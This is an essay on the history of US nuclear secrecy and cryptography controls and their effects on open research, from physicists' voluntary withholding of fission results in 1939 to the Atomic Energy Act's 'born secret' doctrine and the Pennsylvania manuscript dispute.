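# Effects of nuclear secrecy and cryptography controls on open academic research

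## How governments restrict research, and how a restriction can cost a science

Research secrecy is the practice by which a state keeps scientific or technical knowledge from spreading, usually because an enemy could turn it into a weapon. In the United States it dates largely from the Second World War. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, writes in *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* that before 1940 the country had almost no restrictions on scientific exchange apart from a little military work. Since then the government has classified nuclear research, treated some nuclear knowledge as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and licensed encryption software as a munition. Each measure was aimed at a fairly narrow danger, such as a foreign bomb or a foreign message that American intelligence could not read, but each also affected people doing ordinary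 physics, mathematics or engineering in related fields.

Governments now face the same question about machine learning, because the most capable AI models have become useful for breaking into computer systems. A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure this ability, but it keeps developers' cooperation voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

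### Some physics and some cryptography

An atomic nucleus can release energy in two ways. In fission, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, such as that of uranium. This releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938. In fusion, light nuclei (usually forms of hydrogen) join into heavier ones. Fusion requires temperatures of many millions of degrees. A hydrogen bomb reaches them with a fission explosion, and civilian researchers try to reach them with magnets or lasers.

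Physicists in several countries understood the principle of the chain reaction by the spring of 1939. The hard part of making a bomb is obtaining the fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain the reaction fast enough to explode. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a state must make it in a reactor. Uranium occurs naturally, but fewer than one in a hundred of its atoms are the useful isotope, uranium-235. Isotopes of an element differ in mass but hardly at all in chemistry, so separating them takes large and delicate plants, which makes highly enriched uranium expensive. In the 1950s it cost about $25,000 a kilogram, compared with about $40 for ordinary uranium metal, as the historian of science Peter Galison (2004) reported in *Removing Knowledge*. The government kept the price of enriched uranium secret until 1955, presumably because it could have given clues to how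 the plants worked.

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back, using a secret number called the key. A well-made cipher stays safe even if the enemy knows the method, as long as they cannot guess the key. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so key length matters a great deal. The US government's standard cipher of 1977 had a 56-bit key. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits still counted as munitions. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one.

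Until the 1970s, two correspondents needed the same key, which they had to share in secret beforehand. Public-key cryptography, which academics published in that decade, gives each person a linked pair of keys, one published and one private. Anyone can lock a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can open it, so strangers can write to each other in secret. The method is mathematics and needs no factory or rare metal, so once it is in print, anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

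### The instruments of restriction

The government has six main instruments, given here roughly from the heaviest to the lightest.

Classification is an official's decision that only cleared people may see a piece of information. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009), the information must belong to the government or come from work done by it, for it or under its control. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The order exempts basic research "not clearly related to the national security" and limits how long information stays classified, normally to ten years and in most cases to no more than 25. Any document that draws on classified information must carry the same marking, which is called derivative classification. Galison counted some 4,100 officials who could make original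 classification decisions in 2001. They made 260,678 that year, and other staff made 32.8 million derivative ones. Classification binds government employees, contractors and grantees who hold clearances. Someone who leaks can lose the clearance and the job, and may be prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917, one of the statutes around which Galison built his history of American secrecy, *Secrecy in Three Acts*.

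Secrecy by subject matter reaches further, because it applies without any official's decision. Information about nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and its use for energy falls into a legal category called Restricted Data. Such data are "born secret", meaning secret from the moment they exist, whoever produces them and wherever. Quist explained in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that a physicist with no clearance and no government money could write down an idea that she then has no right to keep. The law forbids her to pass it to anyone without authorisation, and Galison noted that, on a strict reading, she could be arrested for espionage merely for possessing the page. The government has rarely applied the law this strictly to private researchers. In June 2001, the Secretary of Energy made the first formal finding, under rules issued in 1998, that privately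 produced information was Restricted Data. The information concerned a laser method of isotope separation.

A third instrument is the secrecy order, which the government can impose on inventors who apply for a patent. Under the U.S. Code's chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency head believes that publication would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government has no stake in it. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose it and every claim for compensation, and the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* adds a fine of up to $10,000,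 up to two years in prison, or both.

According to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 of these orders were still in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 45 in fiscal 2020. Few apply to private inventors whose work the government does not own. There were 39 such orders in fiscal 2017 (Federation of American Scientists, 2017) and none in 2024. The government had not released its criteria when the Federation of American Scientists reviewed the 2018 figures, so outsiders could not tell how broad a range of inventions the orders could cover.

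Export controls require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. They also cover deemed exports, in which a foreign national receives the information inside the United States. The National Research Council reported that officials have applied the rule on technical data to open scientific meetings in the United States because foreigners can attend them. A lecturer can therefore need an export licence to speak at a domestic meeting. The controls apply to anyone who ships or shares listed items, and violators risk fines and prison. The Export Control Act of 1949 also exempted decisions about what to list from most public comment and judicial review.

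In prepublication review, an author submits a paper to a government body before it is published. People with security clearances have often signed agreements that require this, and they risk their jobs and sometimes prosecution if they refuse. Review can also be voluntary. From 1980, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reviewed academic cryptography papers under a scheme that authors could legally ignore.

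Conditions on grants are the mildest kind of restriction. They bind only researchers who take the money, and the usual penalty is losing it. But they still give an agency leverage over a field that has few other funders. In 1980 the NSA offered to replace the National Science Foundation as the funder of all unclassified cryptographic research, which would have let it vet every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies should continue to fund the research.

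### What a field can lose

The most obvious loss is that open researchers see some results late or never. They repeat finished work, and they sometimes miss a fact from a neighbouring field that would have solved their problem. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, acknowledged to a Senate committee in 1946 that scientists do better the more they know of related fields, and that secrecy was probably reducing some scientists' ability to do their best work. He thought secrecy was worth this loss. Galison pointed out that gamma-ray bursts, now a major subject of astrophysics, were first detected in a secret effort to watch for Soviet nuclear tests from satellites. Open astronomers learned of the discovery late, but the satellites would not have existed without the secret programme.

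In independent rediscovery, open researchers find what others already hold in secret, so somebody pays for the same result twice. Rediscovery also limits how long a secret can last, because several groups tend to reach a result at about the same time when a field is ripe. Quist gave the example of the number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Enrico Fermi's group in New York had an estimate of two by mid-March 1939. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris reported 3.5 on April 7, and two Soviet physicists reported between two and four the same month. Nobody was effectively guarding the number at the time, so the example shows how briefly it could have stayed secret but doesn't measure the harm secrecy does to research.

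Secrecy also keeps work from outsiders who would have spotted its mistakes. The few people cleared to check a classified report may not include anyone expert enough to do it, and those who are expert often have a stake in the project. Quist cited the Royal Navy, which chose an inferior system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913, so secretly that few could object, and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland. Galison cited the American atomic-powered aeroplane and the X-ray laser. The government spent heavily on both, and he argued that neither could have survived open international review. He may well be right, though open programmes also consume large sums, and these two projects cannot be rerun in public to test his claim.

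A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful research for fear that it might be unlawful. Vague or unpublished rules make this more likely, because a cautious researcher who cannot tell what is prohibited will also avoid work that is allowed. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the nuclear programme after the war, warned in 1950 that unwise secrecy could "stifle and smother" research in areas it had never restricted. Restrictions do not always have this effect. The National Research Council found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes under the voluntary review, with no apparent long-term chill on academic cryptography, although papers that cryptographers decided not to write would have been hard to detect.

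Scientists can also leave a restricted field for another topic or another country. They work partly for the respect of their peers, which is hard to earn without publishing. The Atomic Energy Commission complained in 1949 that secrecy hampered its hiring, and a 1970 Defense Department report found that highly classified laboratories were finding it increasingly hard to recruit the best minds. However, the people who avoided secret work may have gone into open research in the same field, and the field as a whole shrinks only if they abandon the subject.

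Finally, secrecy puts people without clearances at a disadvantage, because their rivals with clearances know which problems others have already solved and which approaches have failed. This matters a great deal to firms. In Galison's judgement, industry did more than historians, campaigners or scientists to get the Clinton administration to open its files in the 1990s, because companies wanted to use what was in them.

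### What a state can gain

The main benefit to weigh against these harms is that secrecy can delay an adversary. A rival who cannot read a result must spend time and money finding it, and may get it wrong. During the Second World War, German physicists mismeasured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. They concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor and turned to heavy water, but never had enough of it. American scientists had the right value but kept it out of print, so the Germans could not use it to correct their error. Secrecy can damage a country's own research in the same way, by preventing outsiders from correcting its errors.

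Defenders of secrecy also argue that openness helps only if both sides practice it. After an international conference on atomic energy in 1955, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner argued that a country would find it very hard to stay ahead of a rival that learned everything it knew while it remained ignorant of the rival's discoveries. Critics reply that the country with the most laboratories gains the most from ideas that circulate freely, wherever they come from. They think such a country stays safe by advancing faster than its rivals, and that secrecy slows it down.

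Much of this dispute is about time. In 1945 the Tolman Committee, which the Manhattan Project asked to advise on declassification, thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty. Quist, who wrote for classification officials, similarly recommended weighing the delay to the adversary against the delay to one's own country. He treated weapons of mass destruction as a special case because even a short lead in them may matter.

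### Why the net effect is hard to measure

That weighing requires quantities that hardly anyone has. Research that a restriction prevented leaves no record, and even research done in secret is hard to count. Galison estimated that the classified world was five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. He based this on rough assumptions, such as ten pages for each classification decision, and acknowledged that experts disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Pages are also a poor measure of science, since they can contain a troop schedule as easily as a theory of neutron diffusion. The running costs of secrecy are easier to estimate, at about $5.2 billion for government and industry in fiscal 2000, but that figure covers expenses such as salaries and safes and doesn't measure the loss to science.

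Funding also complicates the comparison, because states tend to classify the fields they most want to advance and fund them accordingly. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, kept its staff in separate compartments and still succeeded. But it had also gathered most of the world's leading nuclear scientists, as Quist observed, so the people best able to use the information mostly had it. Its success does not show that secrecy was harmless, just as slow progress in a poorly funded secret programme would not show that secrecy was harmful. A research manager at one American weapons laboratory said that unclassified fields advanced far more than classified ones, and a panel in 1987 blamed secrecy for duplication and errors in Soviet science. Neither comparison controls for funding, talent or politics. A fair test would compare a classified field with the same field left open, at the same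 time and with the same funding, but no such case exists.

Historians and economists rely on indirect evidence. They can compare a field before and after declassification, but governments tend to open a field when something else has also changed, such as its military promise or its budget. In 1970, for instance, a Defense Department task force pointed to America's lead in microwave electronics and computing after the release of wartime research, but those industries had also inherited a great deal of wartime money and training. Secret discoveries that were later disclosed show how long open researchers went without a result, though discoveries that remain secret can't be counted. Court records contain detailed, sworn claims about harm, but the parties who made them wanted to win. Surveys reach researchers who stayed in the field more easily than those who left it. Statistical studies of secrecy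 orders come closest to a fair test because they can compare inventions that officials suppressed with similar ones that they let through. However, these studies measure patents, and much of physics and mathematics is never patented.

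## Physicists withhold their own results, 1939 to 1945

Physicists were the first to restrict nuclear research in the United States, and they did so without a government order. The idea came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee from the Nazis who had been looking for a way to start a nuclear chain reaction since 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart describes how Szilard patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought, correctly, that the chain reaction he had in mind would not work, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

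### An appeal to Paris

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard saw that uranium might sustain the chain reaction he had been looking for. He urged Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He considered a chain reaction unlikely and thought the cautious course was to play it down, while Szilard thought caution required preparing for it.

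On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris he believed was working on the same question. He explained that physicists in New York might soon ask for secrecy and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

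The Columbia group had reached the same result and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay printing. At the end of March, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support.

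Joliot-Curie answered that his opinion was "to publish now". Weart lists several reasons that Joliot-Curie's colleagues later recalled. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group feared that others would break an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew had only two refugees behind it, and that losing the race would cost them funding for nuclear power. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of German hands. In addition, an American news release from February had mistakenly convinced them that a similar discovery was already public. The release actually concerned a weaker, delayed emission of neutrons that cannot sustain a chain reaction. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American account by the physicist Henry Smyth, instead attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*,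 submitted before all the Americans had joined the plan.

The Columbia physicists then released their papers. On April 22 the French published their estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium, and both countries then began official research programmes. Weart thinks that Szilard's plan had come "within an inch of success". That seems generous, because nobody had asked the Soviet physicists who made their own estimate that month to keep quiet. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, found it was common knowledge in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer. A pact that held might have delayed the British and German programmes by some months, but it could hardly have kept either country from learning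 about the subject.

### The review committee of 1940

By the autumn of 1939, physicists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on fission, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. When the war began in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on the subject, but the Americans carried on. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act, but the only response he got, in April 1940, was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

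In February Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold a long paper of his own, which concluded that a reactor could probably work. He also persuaded one of Fermi's graduate students to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Turner agreed to delay publication. Szilard also saw that withholding papers would hurt junior physicists more than established ones, and he suggested paying the junior physicists extra as compensation.

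Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, devised a formal system for reviewing papers. He sat on a committee of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. In an interview with Weart (1975), published as *Gregory Breit*, he recalled that some colleagues were sceptical of his proposal, and that he described his own subcommittee as dealing with isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. Editors sent it any paper on fission they had doubts about. Breit posted copies to the other five members, collected their views and told the editor whether to print. The subcommittee passed harmless papers and sent sensitive ones only to a small circle of researchers, with a promise to publish them eventually under their original dates. The system was voluntary, and within a year the parent committee, which covered every field of military interest, had the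 cooperation of 237 journals.

Several things had changed since Szilard's first attempt. German troops were overrunning France, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. Breit could also write to editors as a member of a national committee, whereas Szilard had neither a job nor an official position. Breit needed to persuade very few people, since John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, handled nearly all important American physics papers.

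The system still depended on someone recognising which results were dangerous. On June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made the element neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step of the process in Turner's withheld paper. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with fission. Protests from physicists as far away as Britain helped Breit win over the remaining doubters.

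In March 1946 Tate listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that the *Physical Review* had withheld, and many of them appeared in the April issue, according to the journal's publisher in APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). They included two reports on the discovery of plutonium that the journal had received in January and March 1941. A footnote quoted in Ball's *Out in the open* (2004) stated that their authors had "voluntarily withheld" the work until the end of the war. They still received credit for it, and two of them, McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

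The list covers only papers submitted to one journal, so it gives little indication of how much open physics the country lost. Smyth notes that so many physicists went into war work that the committee soon had almost nothing to review. TIME's *Science Hush-Hushed* reports that members read 50 papers at a 1942 meeting of the American Physical Society, instead of the usual 150 or more. Secrecy and the lack of people free to do ordinary research both contributed to that drop, and nobody has separated their effects.

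### The graphite measurement

The best argument that withholding worked concerns a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Most reactor designs need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and it must absorb very few of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbed few enough to serve. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, made the same request. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported a much higher figure. Their mistake led the German project to turn to heavy water, in which a rare, heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen. Weart suggests that if Fermi had published, the course of the war might "conceivably" have changed.

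Physicists elsewhere also passed over graphite, independently of Bothe. The French had chosen heavy water, the British followed them after members of the French group escaped to England, and Soviet scientists did not seriously consider carbon at first. Smyth writes that the Columbia figure was appreciably lower than physicists had expected. This weakens the claim that one mistaken experiment led Germany to the wrong choice. But it also makes the secret more valuable, since publication would have corrected a belief shared by physicists in several countries.

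Historians of the German project, among them Mark Walker, raise a more serious objection. In Walker's account, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities in the graphite could explain the high absorption. Army officials then decided that purifying graphite would be too expensive and that heavy water from occupied Norway was the better choice. If so, the Germans would have learned little from Fermi's number that they could not already have learned from Hanle, and cost mattered more than ignorance. Publication might still have changed the officials' minds, because they would have trusted an American result more than one colleague's correction. The Germans would also have needed a larger industrial effort than they ever attempted. Withholding the number probably made a German reactor somewhat less likely, and it did little harm to American research, because the people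 who needed the figure already had it. The evidence does not support the larger claim that it prevented a German bomb.

### Secrecy inside the project

Once the government took over the research, secrecy rules also limited what the scientists could tell each other. Under compartmentalisation, each person received only the information needed for their own task. Quist traces this rule to the National Defense Research Committee, which civilian scientists ran from June 1940, although scientists on the project often blamed the army. The committee's leaders adopted it largely to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets. General Groves later enforced it strictly, for management as well as security reasons. He told a hearing in 1954 that scientists who saw the whole project would be "frittering from one thing to another".

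Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the secrecy, became one of its harshest critics. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had kept American scientists from realising, in the autumn of 1940, that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. British scientists, who shared information more freely, worked it out and told Washington in mid-1941. Without that delay, he said, the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. By his own dates, the delay was less than a year. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, so removing the delay would have brought it forward to about the autumn of 1944, after the Normandy landings. Szilard was also campaigning against military control of atomic energy when he testified. Still, Quist independently judges that two officials' reluctance to share information probably delayed the American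 effort significantly. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the uranium committee, failed to circulate an early draft of the British findings, and Breit was secretive about research on fast neutrons.

Another example is a method of uranium enrichment that the navy had been developing separately. Groves knew of the navy's pilot plant in December 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt the method until 1944. According to Szilard, it did so only after at least two scientists broke the secrecy rules to tell colleagues about it. The army told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Szilard said scientists at first obeyed the rules because they did not see how much damage the rules did, and later broke them deliberately rather than slow down the work.

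The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate that compartmentalisation had nearly caused an accident at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant. He said the staff learned that their uranium solutions could start a chain reaction only because a visitor from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, happened to mention it. A member of the plant's staff later told Quist that they had known of the danger and that measurements showed the original equipment was safe. The secretary of the defence research committee thought that the compartments had probably been too rigid, but that they had made the armed forces more willing to share their own secrets with scientists.

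Compartmentalisation did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. It limits what any one person can reveal, which helps against gossip and spies in minor posts. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, needed to understand the plutonium bomb to do his job, and he passed descriptions of it to Soviet intelligence. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of a recent history of nuclear secrecy, cites the historian Michael Gordin, who found that the Soviet builders still had full American details in only a few cases. Even then, they had to measure the properties of their own materials, because ordinary items such as solder and epoxy differed between the two countries.

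### A noticeable silence

The absence of American papers had already alerted Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, to the American bomb project. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. The *Physical Review* published a report of the discovery, but American physicists did not respond. In 1942 Flerov looked through foreign journals and found that American articles on fission had all but stopped. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and he wrote to Stalin that the silence was a sign of serious work on a bomb. He was right, but his letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet agents had been reporting on the British bomb project since 1941.

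American officials had done little to hide the silence. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now appeared monthly instead of twice a month. Because the field was small, one committee and a few editors could control what was published, but any specialist could also notice when papers stopped appearing. Breit's committee could have made the gap less obvious by withholding only the most important results and allowing other nuclear research to be published. It would then have had to rely on authors and editors to recognise those results, and McMillan and Abelson had already shown that capable physicists could easily miss one.

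## The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear knowledge secret by default, 1946 to 1954

When the war ended, the United States had no law specific to nuclear information. The Espionage Act still bound scientists who had worked on the bomb, but a physicist who had never held a clearance could apparently publish whatever he worked out himself. In October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to act quickly, conceding that limits on scientific communication "may seem drastic and far-reaching", according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *A tale of openness and secrecy* (2012). Former Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against such limits, arguing that Soviet physicists could discover the same facts, so secrecy would gain a little time but seriously harm American research.

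Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the law, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Quist writes that legislators found it hard to draw a line between the two. Early in 1946, news also broke that Soviet spies had been looking for atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. In April the committee handling the bill added the category of Restricted Data, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data. Truman signed the bill on August 1.

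### What the law covered

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* defined Restricted Data as "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

This definition applied regardless of who produced the data or paid for the work, so the law covered private researchers. The criminal clauses applied to anyone who, "lawfully or unlawfully", had a document or information containing such data, so they covered a private author's own notes.

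Other clauses show that Congress expected private people to work in the field. Anyone who made an invention useful for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons had to describe it to the Commission, normally within 60 days, unless they had applied for a patent by then. If the invention had no other use, they could not patent it. Congress also promised compensation to people who lawfully produced fissionable material in privately financed research, and it did not require a licence for research on reactors. The Act therefore let private physicists work in the field without assuring them that they could discuss their research.

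The penalties depended on intent. Someone who passed on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage faced a fine of up to $20,000, up to 20 years in prison, or both. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used in these ways faced up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. No prosecution could begin without the Attorney General's express direction.

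The offences were thus narrower than the definition. If a physicist published a reactor calculation to advance her subject, with no wish to harm anyone, a prosecutor would have had to prove that she had reason to expect harm. This requirement offered a cautious author little reassurance, because foreign governments read physics journals.

### Whether Congress meant "born secret"

The Act does not contain the phrase "born secret", but its text plainly makes information secret without any official decision. The phrase also implies that Congress deliberately extended this rule to the ideas of private citizens, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

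Quist concludes from the legislative history that Congress cared much more about control than about dissemination, and that it considered atomic weapons, power and science largely inseparable. Wellerstein finds the law vague about private work. He notes that officials had assumed during the war that nuclear secrecy covered only what government employees produced.

The Commission's lawyers noticed the problem almost at once. In 1947 the Attorney General advised them that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant the law to cover all atomic development, whether or not the government sponsored it. He admitted that applying the law to private work was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested that Congress could remove laymen's doubts by adding words such as "whatever the source or origin". The Commission passed his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its overseer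 in Congress, which took no action.

By 1953 officials were openly describing atomic information as "born" classified. James Beckerley, the Commission's director of classification, described information about power reactors this way to the Joint Committee. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar association committee on atomic energy, asked Congress to make atomic data "born free" instead, with exceptions for weapons and for anything the Commission had positive reasons to withhold. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 but left its definition of restricted data almost unchanged. The phrase and the confident reading of the Act came from officials, but their reading was fairly close to the text, and Congress did not reject it when it had a clear chance to do so.

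There was little occasion to test the doctrine that nuclear knowledge is secret by default. Until the mid-1950s, the few companies with access to Restricted Data had agreed by contract to follow the Commission's secrecy rules, so the Commission did not need to rely on the statute alone. The government did not ask a court to enforce the doctrine against a private publisher until 1979.

### How information was released

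Since the whole field was secret by default, open research depended on what officials released. The Manhattan Project's scientists had designed a release procedure before Congress passed the Act. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, describes the test that Henry Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to General Groves, devised for Smyth's official account of August 1945. To be released, information had to help readers understand the project or be useful to scientists. It also had to be something competent scientists already knew or could guess. And it had to have no real bearing on bomb production, or be something 15 scientists in a good college laboratory could discover within a year.

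Smyth's account released a large amount of information, but concentrated on basic physics and administrative decisions. Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues cite Wellerstein's argument that this kind of emphasis drew attention away from chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, where the most valued secrets were.

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a policy on everything else. Tolman assembled a committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, which reported within days of its first meeting. The committee weighed reasons for and against release without using a formula. It favoured releasing information that would advance science or technology, whether military or civilian, and information that outsiders largely knew already or could easily obtain by theory or minor experiments. The reasons against release were harm to military security, to the American position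 in international talks, and to patents. The committee considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the grounds for release, but decided this was not a proper criterion.

The committee then sorted the project's topics into those to release immediately, those that might be released, and those to keep secret. Truman approved the policy, and Groves's staff turned it into a guide dated March 30, 1946. The guide was classified, so outsiders could not check whether their topics were permitted. Even reviewers received only the parts for their own fields, because the complete list would have given an overall picture of the project.

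The director of the laboratory that produced a wartime paper had to approve its release first, and then a reviewer who knew the subject did. A senior reviewer settled any disagreement, and an officer at Oak Ridge made the final decision. The army blocked anything that the guide did not expressly list until scientists complained and won the reviewers more discretion. In August 1946 four senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two did not serve the national welfare.

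The army declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946. In 1947, some 120 scientists and engineers reviewed about 1,200 documents for the Commission and recommended releasing more than 1,000. This high approval rate is weak evidence of leniency, because laboratory directors had already screened the documents and the Commission had inherited hundreds of thousands more.

The Commission made more difference when it began to release whole subjects. In August 1948 it lifted restrictions on mathematics, instruments and most physical and biological research, but kept them on the fission process, weapons and the heaviest elements. This effectively ruled out open work on uranium, plutonium or reactor development. Laboratory directors could now release papers in approved fields themselves, and more than half of the technical papers the Commission's laboratories published in 1949 appeared without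 formal review. By 1950 the Commission was deciding borderline cases by asking whether release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. All these counts cover only work inside the government programme.

Officials also used the system for purposes unrelated to security. According to a federal advisory committee that Quist cites, Commission officials told classification staff in 1947 and 1948 to withhold documents about wartime radiation experiments on people. Their stated reasons included lawsuits and public opinion.

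### The Philadelphia manuscript

The best-documented conflict between the new rules and a university began before the Act passed. Nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, five faculty members and four graduate students, had spent the war working on radar, so they had no legal duty to keep the bomb secret. In the autumn of 1945, led by the physicist William Stephens, they held seminars to work out how the bomb functioned, using Smyth's account and prewar scientific papers. They deliberately presented topics in which they were not experts, to show that any competent physicist could do the same. Early in 1946 they sent the results to the publisher McGraw-Hill as a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*.

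The publisher's two readers warned that the War Department would probably consider some passages secret. The authors denounced censorship at a press conference, then agreed to submit the manuscript to the department and asked it to confirm that they were free to publish. The declassification office had never dealt with work from outside the project. One chapter discussed the design of a bomb and used the word "implosion", which officials treated as secret. When an officer charged that the authors had seen classified reports, Stephens replied that the word was in the dictionary. The officer was also suspicious of a figure for plutonium production, which Stephens had taken from the *New York Times*.

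Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, advised the department to say only that the book contained no project work. He saw that marking specific sentences for deletion would tell the uncleared authors which of their guesses were right. Groves still insisted that the section on bomb design be removed. The authors agreed to remove it if he would confirm in writing that they were under no suspicion, but he declined.

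The Commission took over the dispute in January 1947, when the Act made it much more serious. William Parsons, a naval officer who had helped develop the bomb and flown on the Hiroshima mission, heard about the book over drinks with members of the physics department. He suspected the authors had tested their guesses on former Los Alamos staff, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying". He also feared the commissioners could be liable if they allowed publication.

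If the deleted section was Restricted Data, officials also had to recover some 30 or 40 copies that the authors had already sent out. An FBI agent asked Stephens to list the recipients from memory. Stephens asked the Commission which passages it objected to and on what grounds. In February 1948 the Commission replied that it could not approve the book because "in several respects" the text seemed to depart from the 1946 agreement. The book appeared late that year, when little in it was new, and apparently nobody reviewed it. Around the same time, Robert Vought, a former graduate student who had worked on the book, had to defend his involvement at his security clearance hearing.

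The deletion kept nothing from the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs had already supplied better information about the same design. It may have slightly hindered other countries. The government declassified the deleted idea in 1951 so that prosecutors could use it as evidence in the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The deletion came about because the authors asked for permission, and Wellerstein infers that officials would have done nothing in 1946 if the authors had simply published. He found no significant private challenge of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s, which he attributes largely to fear of testing the law. That is plausible, although most academic physicists may not have wanted to write about bomb design anyway.

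### Universities and clearances

Most university researchers encountered the law through contracts. Congress required anyone who accepted the Commission's research money to deny people access to Restricted Data until the FBI had investigated their "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission had approved them. This applied to graduate students as well as professors, so a student whose thesis required secret data could not begin without clearance. Congress also barred the Commission from adding secrecy conditions to research agreements beyond those the law required, so a university could take the money, do unclassified work and publish it.

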